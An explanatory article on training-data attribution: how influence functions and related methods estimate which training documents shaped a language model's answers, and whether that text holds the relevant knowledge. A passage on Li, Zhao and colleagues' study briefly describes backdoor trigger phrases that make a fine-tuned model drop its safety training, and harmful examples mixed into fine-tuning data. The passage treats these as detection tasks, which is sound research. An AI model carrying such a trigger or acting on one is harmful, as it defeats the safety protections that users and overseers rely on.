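# Training-Data Influence and Task-Relevant Knowledge in Language Models

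## What it means for influence to match knowledge

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples contributed to a particular output of a machine-learning model. Its methods score each example by how much it contributed. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the examples are passages of text such as web pages, books, encyclopaedia articles and computer code. Developers can use the scores to trace an error to its source or to choose better training text, and publishers have an interest in any method that could show whose writing an answer drew on. Interpretability researchers look inside the same models for the parts of the network that produce an answer.

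Both kinds of research bear on the claim that the training text that most affects an answer often contains the knowledge the answer needs. For example, a model given the prompt "Warsaw is the capital of" will very likely continue with "Poland", and some passages in its training text made that answer more likely. If the claim holds, many of the passages with the largest effect state or imply that Warsaw is Poland's capital. Researchers call the prompt and its answer together the query. A proponent is a training example that a method ranks as raising the probability of the answer.

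### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training runs the model over a very large body of text, the corpus, and corrects it as it goes. The measure of error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

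loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

In "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", only the loss on the last word indicates whether the model has learned the fact. If the model gives "Poland" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that token is about 0.7. If it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. A document's loss is the average over all its tokens, most of which have little to do with any fact that interests a researcher.

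Training changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns text into probabilities. For each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After that, all that remains of the text is a slight shift in weights that every other document also shifts. The network has no entry for Warsaw with a source attached, so attribution is a research problem rather than a lookup.

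Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A layer typically has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*). The attention block contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, for instance from "Warsaw" to the final "of", where the model makes its prediction. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. Activations are the numbers these parts compute anew for each prompt, using weights that stay fixed once training ends. A component is any part of the network that a researcher chooses to study, such as a head, a layer or a direction in the activations.

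### Why the claim could be false

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* that a model's knowledge "must derive from its training data". That is true of the corpus as a whole, but it leaves open which documents the model learned a fact from and whether a person would recognise them as relevant. They point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says so, or infer it from one that says he was born in Honolulu and never mentions Hawaii.

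A model also needs more than exposure to a fact to produce it as an answer. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on invented countries and capitals. The first copy began with plain statements ("The capital of A is B"), and the second began with the same facts in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B". Both then received identical training on new facts, all in plain statements, and both could complete those statements almost perfectly. But when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", the first copy gave the right capital 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%. The earlier training that made this difference contained none of the tested facts. Earlier training on entries that paired each country with another country's capital still raised accuracy on the list prompt to 63.9%.

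Prompts that shared no two-token sequence with the earlier forms gained little, so the model learned something fairly specific to particular wordings. Still, a ranking of the training text by its effect on the answer to the list prompt would place a good deal of text about other countries near the top.

Repetition causes a different problem. Suppose a thousand web pages state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Removing one changes almost nothing, because the other 999 remain, but removing all of them might erase the fact. Each page then has a tiny influence even though the group is indispensable, and an oddity that occurs only once could rank above all of them.

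There is also direct evidence that models learn facts from more than the obvious documents. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text and intermediate versions are public. They picked facts that a model had just learned, took the stretch of training immediately before, replaced every document in it that named both the subject and the object of the fact, and reran that stretch. Accuracy on those facts dropped but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Documents from earlier in training, which they left unchanged, may account for some of the remaining accuracy. Learning stopped entirely only when they replaced every document that named either the subject or the object, which was between 17% and 44% of the text.

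### Two causal questions

"What caused this answer?" can mean two things, and researchers use different experiments for each.

Influence is the change in a model's output that would result from removing, adding or reweighting a training example. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes it as the counterfactual effect of adding one more copy of the example to the dataset. Measuring influence directly means comparing two models with different training histories on the same prompt. Retraining a large model once for every document is impractical, so researchers mostly estimate influence from gradients.

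Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component, and it requires no training data. In the version that Mueller and colleagues describe, a researcher runs a trained model on a prompt, runs it again with one component's activation set to a different value, and compares the outputs. For example, if the original answer is "Poland", the researcher might replace an attention head's activation with the value it had on a prompt about Lima. If "Poland" then becomes much less likely, the head carried information that the answer depended on. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) applies this procedure to sums, changing the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and recording how the probability of the result shifts.

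Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Mediation might identify a head that passes the country's name to the end of the prompt. But that head may do the same for every city, and also for authors and their languages, so its weights reflect a wide range of text, and knowing that it matters does not identify any particular page about Poland. Conversely, a researcher may learn that a certain travel guide raised the probability of "Poland" without learning where in the network the effect occurs. Anthropic found that influence was spread about evenly across the layers when averaged over many queries, but was often concentrated in some layers for particular queries.

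Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, compared the two approaches on three small models. They turned a method for finding important neurons into a ranking of training examples by picking out those that relied on the same neurons as the test question, then compared this with the ranking from influence methods. The two selections hardly overlapped. This is not very surprising, since two inputs can use the same neurons without either having shaped them, but it means that neither list can replace the other. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the approaches share most of their mathematics but give complementary information, so neither alone is enough to understand a model's behaviour.

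### A scale of relevance

To test the claim, a researcher has to decide when a text contains the knowledge an answer needs. For simple facts, texts fall into a natural order, from those that state the fact to those with no discernible connection to it. The example below shows this order for the prompt "Warsaw is the capital of" and the answer "Poland", using invented training sentences.

| Relation to the query | Invented training sentence | How it could raise the probability of "Poland" |
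|---|---|---|
| States or entails the fact | Poland's capital, Warsaw, lies on the Vistula. | Supplies the fact |
| Names both entities | Snow fell across Poland, and Warsaw had the worst of it. | Ties the two names together |
| Names one entity | Poland exported more apples last year. | Makes "Poland" a likelier word in general |
| Shares only the sentence form | Lima is the capital of Peru. | Teaches that a country comes next |
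| No visible relation | Sift the flour before adding the eggs. | Unclear, perhaps not at all |

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) sort proponents in much the same way in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, but without a separate category for sentence form. The boundaries between categories are not sharp. For one query about a man's native language, the top proponent is a passage that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a sensible guess but does not strictly entail it. They used a second language model to judge which passages entail a fact, and when they checked a sample of its judgements by hand, just over half of the errors were borderline cases of this sort.

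The ordering reflects how a human reader would see the connection, and effects on the model may not follow it. "Lima is the capital of Peru" could easily help the model with the Warsaw query more than the sentence about snow. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), who also use Warsaw and Poland as an example, trained a small model on Wikipedia and looked at the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence for each of a set of facts. Only 19% of those sentences named both entities, and 66% named just one. Sentences that name one entity are far more common to begin with, so the 19% understates how influential sentences naming both tend to be. Sentences that name only one entity can also contribute to recall. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model still recalled many facts in Persian after the removal of every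 Persian sentence that named both subject and object, and removing all sentences with the subject reduced recall more.

Arithmetic does not fit this scale. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) gave a model with seven billion weights the query "(7 − 4) × 7". A page containing the same expression and the result, 21, would be the counterpart of a sentence that states the fact. But a worked example such as "(9 − 2) × 5: first 9 − 2 = 7, then 7 × 5 = 35" is arguably more useful, even though it contains neither the question nor the answer. It contains procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to reach an answer, and there is a good case that this is the knowledge a model needs for a query that requires calculation.

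### What would count for and against the claim

The word "often" in the claim needs a standard of comparison. In the collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences that Chang and colleagues searched, an average of 2.5 sentences stated a given fact. A method that ranked one of those sentences in its top ten for even a tenth of all facts would do far better than chance, but most of the sentences it returned would still not state the fact. It is therefore much easier to support the claim that relevant text is over-represented among the influential examples than the claim that it makes up most of them.

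Retraining would provide the best evidence that influence matches knowledge. If a model can no longer answer a question after the text stating the fact is removed from its training data, but still can after an equal amount of other text is removed, that supports the claim. An answer that survives the removal, or that suffers more from the loss of text with no apparent bearing on it, would count against the claim. Influence rankings are weaker evidence either way because they only estimate what retraining would show.

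A method might return highly influential documents for the Warsaw query, hardly any of which say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The model may really learn from unexpected text. Jang and colleagues' experiment shows that this can happen, and Chang and colleagues found that further training on sentences that state a fact raised the fact's probability less than training on the proponents their influence method chose.

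The influence estimate may also be wrong, even when the model learned from the expected text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model made-up facts, so they knew which documents had supplied each one. Standard influence methods frequently failed to find those documents. In one case, the method ranked a document 582nd out of 1,000 even though it had taught the model the fact. Changing the loss used to compute the gradients moved the document to first place.

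A third possibility is that the notion of relevance is too narrow. Anyone who judged relevance by searching for the number 21 would dismiss the worked example about (9 − 2) × 5 as irrelevant. Sindlinger and colleagues note similarly for grammar that "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model with "the boy hurt himself", although the first sentence lacks the reflexive pronoun they were testing for.

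All three can be true of the same list. In principle, a researcher can expose a wrong estimate by removing the surprising documents, retraining the model, and checking whether "Poland" becomes less likely. In practice the results are noisy. Nadkarni and colleagues got different outcomes from repeated runs on the same data and had to average several runs for each condition. Retraining also cannot settle whether an influential document is unexpected or merely relevant in a broader sense, because that depends on what the researcher counts as knowledge. The sentence about Lima matches the Warsaw query if the relevant knowledge includes how "capital of" sentences are worded, but not if it is only the fact about Warsaw. Either definition is defensible if the researcher chooses it before looking at the ranking. If the definition can expand afterwards to include whatever turned out to be influential,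 no result could count against the claim that influence matches knowledge.

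## How a training document's influence is estimated, and where the estimate fails

Leave-one-out retraining measures a document's influence directly, by training the model again without it. Chang and colleagues trained on a corpus of 365 million passages, so ranking them all this way would take 365 million more training runs. An influence function estimates the same quantities from one trained model. Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning.

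### From removal to a formula

The derivation begins by turning removal into a matter of degree. Training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L over n documents. Now give one document, z, a little extra emphasis ε:

minimise (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training. Setting ε = 1/n has the same effect as adding a second copy of z to the corpus, and setting ε = −1/n has the same effect as removing z, because the extra term cancels the document's share of the average. As ε varies, the best weights trace out a curve, θ(ε), and the influence function is the slope of that curve at ε = 0.

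To find the slope, consider what holds the weights in place. At the minimum, the documents' gradients cancel out. Extra emphasis on z adds a pull of ε g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and the weights move until the rest of the corpus pulls back equally hard. How far they have to move depends on the curvature of the average loss. The Hessian, H, records this curvature as a square table of second derivatives with one row and one column for every weight. The balance of forces is H Δθ + ε g(z) = 0, which gives

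dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z)

The weights must move further to restore the balance where the loss surface is nearly flat than where it curves sharply. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples.

The last step goes from the weights to the query. Let g(q) be the gradient of the query's loss, −log p(answer | prompt). Multiplying it by the shift in the weights, entry by entry, and summing gives the effect on the answer:

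influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

With this sign convention, a positive score means z is a proponent, so giving it more weight raises the log probability of the answer. Removing z lowers that log probability by roughly the score divided by n. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they track the query's loss instead, and other papers use either convention.

Much of the method's appeal is that H⁻¹ g(q) only has to be computed once per query. Each document then requires one gradient and one dot product.

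### A worked example

The smallest possible model is a single number θ. If it is fit to the targets 1, 1 and 4 by squared error, the loss on a target y is (θ − y)², and the best fit is the mean, 2. Without the 4, the best fit is 1.

The formula uses the gradient of the loss on the 4, which at θ = 2 is 2 × (2 − 4) = −4, and the second derivative of the average loss, which is 2. The slope is therefore −(1/2) × (−4) = 2. Removing the 4 corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the predicted shift is −0.67 and the predicted fit is 1.33. The predicted shift is in the right direction but is only two thirds of the actual shift.

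The error arises because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. Here the curve is θ(ε) = (2 + 4ε)/(1 + ε), which equals 1 at ε = −1/3. With more data, removing one example is a smaller step along the curve, so the error shrinks. For n targets with mean m, removing y shifts the mean by (m − y)/(n − 1), while the formula gives (m − y)/n. The estimate is 67% of the true shift when n is 3, 99% when n is 100, and nearly 100% for a corpus of millions. Removing a third of the corpus, however, is a large step whatever the corpus's size.

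A known correction removes this error by dividing the estimate by one minus the share of the fit that the example controls. Here the share is 1/3, and −0.67 divided by 2/3 is −1, the right answer. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, start from a formula with a similar divisor, then drop the divisor because it made little difference to their results.

Suppose the query is the target 1. Its loss at θ = 2 is 1 and its gradient is 2. The 4 gets a score of 2 × (1/2) × (−4) = −4, and each of the 1s gets +2, so the formula puts the examples in the right order. But it predicts the loss poorly. Its estimate of the loss after removing the 4 is 1 − 4/3 = −0.33, which is impossible because squared error cannot be negative. The formula estimates the effect on the query with a second straight-line approximation on top of the first. Attribution mostly relies on the order of the scores, so this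 error matters less than a wrong order would.

Koh and Liang tested the formula on handwritten digits using logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum. For the 500 training images with the largest scores, the predicted changes closely matched those from retraining. They also found that without the curvature term H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

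### Making the formula fit a language model

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian H has a billion billion entries. It is too large to store or invert, so practical methods differ mainly in what they substitute for it.

The crudest choice is to leave out the inverse Hessian. Gradient similarity does this and scores a document by the dot product of g(q) and g(z). One training step on z moves the weights against g(z), and the dot product estimates how much that step lowers the query's loss. TracIn, a method from 2020, sums these products over several versions of the model saved during training. Gradient similarity ignores the effect of the other documents, so it treats a weight change that half the corpus would immediately counteract the same as one that no other document affects.

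EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps much more. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the Anthropic post cited earlier, used it on models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC first treats the layers as independent, which reduces H to one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient at each token is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. EK-FAC assumes that these two vary independently, so it can replace the block with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have 16 trillion entries, while the two tables have 17 million in total. The eigenvalue correction then keeps the directions from this approximation but remeasures the curvature along each one.

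EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, and Grosse and colleagues also held the attention weights fixed and computed influence only through the MLPs. EK-FAC still matched the accuracy of LiSSA, an older iterative method that can need thousands of steps for each query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

The method also needs the gradients of the training documents, and calculating them for an entire pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues reduced this work partly by compressing the gradients of many queries and processing them together, so that they could use each training gradient for all the queries. They also kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this filter biases the results, since it excludes documents that are related in meaning but not in wording.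 This bias is serious when testing whether influential text is relevant, because the passages left after filtering are already somewhat relevant before their influence is measured.

TRAK compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which reduces billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between documents. The curvature table then has only a few thousand rows, so ordinary software can invert it. TRAK also treats the model as linear around its final weights, averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Because the random matrix does not depend on the query, a researcher can store the compressed gradients once and search them for every new question. The compression loses some fine detail, which matters more when there are many similar facts to tell apart.

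TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues built for an eight-billion-weight model, combines several of these ideas. For the query and for every training passage it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to nearly all the weights.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimizer (the program that updates the weights) already tracked during training. This stops a few weights with habitually large gradients from dominating.
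3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. Correct for curvature, with a table estimated partly from training passages and partly from the evaluation queries.
5. Scale the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two results. The fourth step, which is specific to the task, corrects for the wording that queries share. Every query of the form "X is the capital of" has a similar gradient component from its sentence form, and without a correction, text that only matches the template fills the top of the list. Including the queries in the curvature table reduces the weight of about a thousand of these shared directions. TrackStar therefore deliberately discards part of the influence that text such as "Lima is the capital of Peru" has on the Warsaw query. This is sensible for finding the source of a fact, but the ranking no longer reflects everything that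 raised the probability of "Poland".

### Why long and odd documents rise to the top

A dot product depends on both the angle between two gradients and their lengths. If the query's gradient has length 1, a short passage whose gradient also has length 1 and points in a fairly similar direction (cosine 0.5) scores 0.5. A rambling page whose gradient has length 100 and is nearly unrelated to the query's (cosine 0.02) scores 2, so it ranks higher.

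A document can have a large gradient for two reasons. A passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so longer passages tend to have larger ones. Text that the model predicts badly also has a large gradient at each token, which is why the 4 in the worked example has a gradient twice the size of either 1's. Koh and Liang point out that examples with high training loss get more influence, so outliers can dominate.

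In the worked example this is correct, because the 4 does pull the fit hardest. But an outlier like that affects nearly every query, so we learn little from it about any one of them. Scaling gradients to length 1 makes the score measure a document's effect on this query relative to its effect on the model overall. That score can rank documents, but it no longer estimates how large a change retraining would produce.

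Scaling gradients to length 1 changes the rankings substantially. When Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with plain gradient similarity, the top ten results included a sentence stating the fact for 11.4% of facts. Scaling raised this to 35.8%, and the full TrackStar method reached 49.6%. Scaling also raised the tail-patch score, the change in an answer's probability after one further training step on a retrieved document, from 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points. This is more surprising, because the score doesn't penalise a document for disturbing the rest of the model, so the documents with the largest raw gradients would be expected to do best. Chang and colleagues conclude that the raw scores are quite noisy.

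Their replication of TRAK, which does no such scaling, performed far worse when it had to search more candidates. For each fact, they took the reciprocal of the rank of the first sentence stating it, then averaged these values across facts, so a perfect method would score 1. TRAK scored 0.401 when it ranked about 300 candidates per fact and 0.001 when it ranked the full set. They attribute the drop largely to the missing normalization and to TRAK's choice of loss.

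### Following the training run

Unrolling traces a document's effect through training, whereas all of the methods above rely mainly on the finished model. Extra emphasis on a document at one training step shifts the weights slightly, and every later step stretches, shrinks or turns that shift. By following the shift to the end of training, a researcher gets the derivative of the final weights with respect to that emphasis, without assuming that training reached a minimum or that there is only one.

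MAGIC (2025) computes this derivative exactly for a single run, with the data order and all random choices held fixed. SOURCE (2024) uses less computation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating gradients and curvature as constant within each. Sindlinger and colleagues note that both methods could match leave-one-out retraining more closely than influence functions do, but exclude them from their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries.

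Bayesian influence functions also avoid inverting H. They sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones and record each set's loss on the document and on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the document counts as a proponent. On a smooth bowl-shaped loss surface, this gives the same answer as the formula, up to scale, and it remains well defined where H has no inverse. However, it requires repeated passes over every candidate document, and the result depends on how far the samples are from the trained weights.

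### Which question the estimate answers

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Language models satisfy neither condition.

Developers stop training well before the loss stops falling, so the training documents' gradients do not sum to zero at the final weights. If a researcher continues training from those weights without one document, much of the change comes from the extra training rather than from removing the document.

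The curvature problem appears if the single number in the worked example is replaced by two, a and b, whose sum is the prediction. Then a = 1, b = 1 fits the data as well as a = 0, b = 2. The loss is flat in the direction that raises a and lowers b by the same amount, so inverting H would mean dividing by zero. Large networks have many such directions, and before training has finished, the curvature in some directions is negative.

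To fix this, researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is related to H but never has negative curvature, and add a constant λ to its diagonal, which they call damping. This makes the matrix invertible, but it also changes the answer. Damping penalizes moving the weights away from their current values. In the worked example, a damping of 0.5 changes the predicted fit from 1.33 to 1.47.

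In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed that the damped formula estimates what they call the proximal Bregman response function. It adjusts the finished model's weights to raise or lower the loss on one document, while keeping the weights close to their current values and the model's predictions on the training data close to what they are now. The Bregman divergence measures how far those predictions have moved. For the usual language-model loss, this is like continuing to train with the model's own predictions as the correct answers, plus a nudge to raise or lower the loss on that document. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped formula gives the exact influence for this problem, rather than an approximation to the original one.

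They tested this by deleting 20 training examples, one at a time, and comparing the predicted change in test loss with the actual change. The table gives the correlations for five networks trained on handwritten digits. A cold start means retraining from the original starting point, and a warm start means continuing to train from the finished weights.

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | Proximal Bregman response |
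|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns are noisy because there were only 20 deletions per network. The −0.55 becomes 0.01 when the comparison uses ranks instead of raw values. Even so, the last column clearly differs from the first two.

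Bae and colleagues then split the gap between the formula and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. It starts from the finished weights, stays near them, and is applied to a model that has not converged. The other two are errors from the straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse. The first three made up most of the gap for all the neural networks tested. The networks included a small two-layer transformer trained on English text, for which the lack of convergence contributed most.

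Bae and colleagues regard this as partly good news, since some tasks, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not require exact leave-one-out effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, however, reports that the original, undamped version performs poorly in practice, and presents the proximal version as a way to drop the original's unrealistic assumptions.

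The substitution matters, though, for tracing where knowledge came from. Suppose an early batch of text taught the model what sentences with "capital of" are for, and the model then learned thousands of facts that depended on this. Retraining without the batch might damage all of them. The proximal question holds the model's other predictions nearly fixed, so it largely excludes such knock-on effects. For the same reason, Grosse and colleagues expect their estimates to miss the formation of complex circuits and wholesale reorganisations of a model's internal representations. A related problem is that a model can learn a common fact so thoroughly that the pages stating it produce almost no gradient by the end of training. Chang and colleagues suspect this is one reason such pages appear less often among the proponents of the most frequent facts.

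### Variation between training runs

Retraining is itself noisy, as the repeated runs by Nadkarni and colleagues showed. Changing only the random seed (the starting point for a run's random choices) produces differences that can easily be larger than the effect of one document among millions.

Park and colleagues dealt with this by removing a lot of data at once and averaging. They drew 100 random halves of a training set and trained five models on each. To predict a model's output, they added up the attribution scores of the examples in its half. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the 100 halves. TRAK scored about as well as a method that fits its scores directly to the results of thousands of training runs, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Standard influence functions scored significantly worse.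 The tests used image classifiers and BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a question.

Researchers cannot repeat the pretraining of a large language model 500 times, so they must either test at a much smaller scale or estimate influence for a single run with its randomness fixed, as MAGIC does. The second option gives a precise answer, but part of that answer could be specific to the random seed.

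### A negative result on large models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to influence functions on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with seven billion weights each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They compared gradient similarity and two curvature-based methods, LiSSA and DataInf, with a much simpler method, RepSim, which ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations on them resemble its activations on the query.

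In the first task, researchers mixed 20 examples of harmful requests and answers with ordinary instructions, then used each method to look for the source of a harmful answer. When half of the data was harmful, the influence methods ranked a harmful example first at least 92.5% of the time on Llama 2. When only 8% was harmful, they did so 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for RepSim. On Mistral, the rates were 10.0% to 21.2% for the influence methods and 96.0% for RepSim.

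The second task was to match test items to training examples of the same class. On Llama 2, the influence methods were right 26.7% to 33.2% of the time for emotions and 14% to 39% for grammatical transformations, but 98% or more for types of arithmetic problem. RepSim was right 88.5% of the time for emotions and 100% for the other two. The third task concerned backdoors, which are trigger phrases that make a fine-tuned model drop its safety training. With five different triggers in the data, the influence methods found an example with the right trigger at most 42.6% of the time on Llama 2, while RepSim found one every time.

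Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the damping is much larger than the curvature, so the inverse multiplies every direction by close to the same constant, and the methods that take more compute reduce to gradient similarity. Their results fit this, since LiSSA and plain gradient similarity often score within a point of each other. The supporting theorem requires only that few directions have any curvature, but the approximation also needs the damping to be large compared with the curvature in those directions. If a direction has curvature 10 and the damping is 0.1, the correct multiplier is about 0.1, but the constant would be 10. Training gradients tend to lie in such high-curvature directions because the Gauss–Newton matrix is built from closely related gradients.

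Their second explanation is that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the influence methods did vary considerably from one saved version of the model to the next. The third is that changes in the weights do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved the weights by a distance of 0.13 whether the data was harmless or harmful, but the success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 points with the harmful data. This comparison does not count against the formula, which multiplies the shift in the weights by the query's gradient. The formula can therefore assign entirely different effects to two shifts of equal length, depending on their direction.

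Li and colleagues mostly judged correctness by assuming that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the query. This assumption is well supported for the harmful examples, at least as a group, because the model became unsafe when they were present and stayed safe without them. It is weaker for emotions, because a model could plausibly learn just as much from an example of the opposite emotion. In one of their illustrations, the query is a set of instructions for insider trading and DataInf's top result is a set of tips on recycling paper. They treat this as a plain failure, and it probably is, but both texts are numbered lists, and a document that teaches the format does raise the probability of the answer.

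In their one check that involved training, they fine-tuned fresh models on the examples each method had selected. For emotions and grammar, the models trained on RepSim's selections did better. This is evidence against using these influence methods to choose data, but it does not test whether the methods can predict the effect of removing data.

### Evidence on the other side

Li and colleagues' results do not show that the better estimators fail, because they did not test EK-FAC and the formulas they give do not include the scaling to length 1 that made such a difference for Chang and colleagues. But the evidence for EK-FAC is narrower than its reputation suggests. Grosse and colleagues validated it against the proximal Bregman response, and they say they did not address how well that response captures the training phenomena of interest.

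Unrolling has the stronger record when estimates are compared with actual retraining. In the papers that introduced them, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods did, especially for models that had not converged, and MAGIC's predictions were near-optimal in the settings tested. These experiments were far smaller than the pretraining of a large model. For grammar, Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and others (2026) in which removing the sentences with the highest influence lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number at random, even after setting aside the sentences that contained the grammatical pattern itself. This shows that influence scores can identify text that matters as a group, though not that they can predict each document's effect.

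The estimates seem to carry information about causes, but how much appears to depend heavily on the method, the scaling and the stage of training. A ranking from an unnormalized gradient method on a fine-tuned model deserves little trust without a check.

### How far the methods agree

If several methods measure the same thing with some error, they should rank documents similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (November 2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used the similarity of text embeddings (lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text to represent its meaning), and three used the words that documents share. The researchers fine-tuned seven models of up to eight billion weights on each of five datasets, then scored 1,000 random documents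 for each of the 35 fine-tuned models.

The methods fell into families according to the information they use. Methods in the same family represented documents very similarly, but their rankings often agreed only moderately. Methods from different families agreed little in either respect, and the correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. This pattern held across models and datasets.

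Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The gradient methods and their curvature-corrected counterpart did well on this test, even though their overall rankings were almost uncorrelated. They take this to mean that methods can agree on pairs of documents without agreeing on the whole list. But the test fits a separate coefficient, positive or negative, for each query, so one method's scores could predict another's ranking perfectly even if the two rankings were exactly reversed. Some of the apparent agreement could therefore come from queries where the methods rank documents in opposite orders.

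When the researchers looked at examples by hand, they found that BM25, the word-matching method, often matched repeated prompt templates, while methods based on gradients and embeddings tended to group examples with a similar structure or a similar kind of answer. The study did no retraining, so it doesn't show which family is right. But the difference is a reason not to filter candidates with a fast method from one family before ranking them with a compute-heavy method from another, such as using word overlap to choose candidates for an influence function. It also means that whether influential text appears to be relevant text may depend on which method produced the ranking.

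## Factual answers: stating a fact and changing the prediction

Facts are useful for comparing influential text with relevant text, because a researcher can list in advance which sentences state a fact and then check how high a method ranks them. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues built the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing, their name for the task of finding the training examples that led a model to output a given fact.

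### The first fact-tracing benchmark

The main difficulty was establishing the right answers, since a model may have learned any well-known fact from its original training text. Akyürek and colleagues therefore taught a model new facts. They fine-tuned mT5, which had already trained on web text including Wikipedia, on about 1.5 million fill-in-the-blank examples. These came from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts labeled with the facts each sentence expresses. The main test used only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

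Ranking every example by gradients would have taken too long, so for each fact the gradient methods ranked a few hundred candidates. These were all the sentences that stated the fact, BM25's top 100, 100 random sentences with the same answer, and 100 other random sentences. The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, or MRR:

MRR = (1/N) Σ 1/rank(q)

Here N is the number of queries and rank(q) is the position of the first sentence that states the fact. If the positions for three facts are 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. The MRR depends mostly on the top few positions. Moving a sentence from second to first adds as much as moving it from the bottom of the list to second.

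BM25 still scored highest, with an MRR of 0.776. It matches words, giving rare ones more weight, and does not use the model. The gradient method TracIn scored 0.486 on the fine-tuned model, and a method that compared the model's internal activations scored 0.643. The best combination of these two methods scored 0.677.

TracIn did better, at 0.624, when it used versions of the model saved before fine-tuning. This is odd because the method is supposed to detect what the model learned during fine-tuning. Some of its success probably came from similarity between texts rather than from learning.

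Akyürek and colleagues suspected that real facts put the gradient methods at a disadvantage. The queries and the Wikipedia sentences use the same names, which favors word matching. The model may also have partly known many of the facts before fine-tuning, which would have left little gradient signal, a problem they called saturation. To remove both problems, they invented 5,000 entities with several names each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and linked them at random. On these facts, TracIn ranked a correct example first every time, while BM25's MRR was 0.877.

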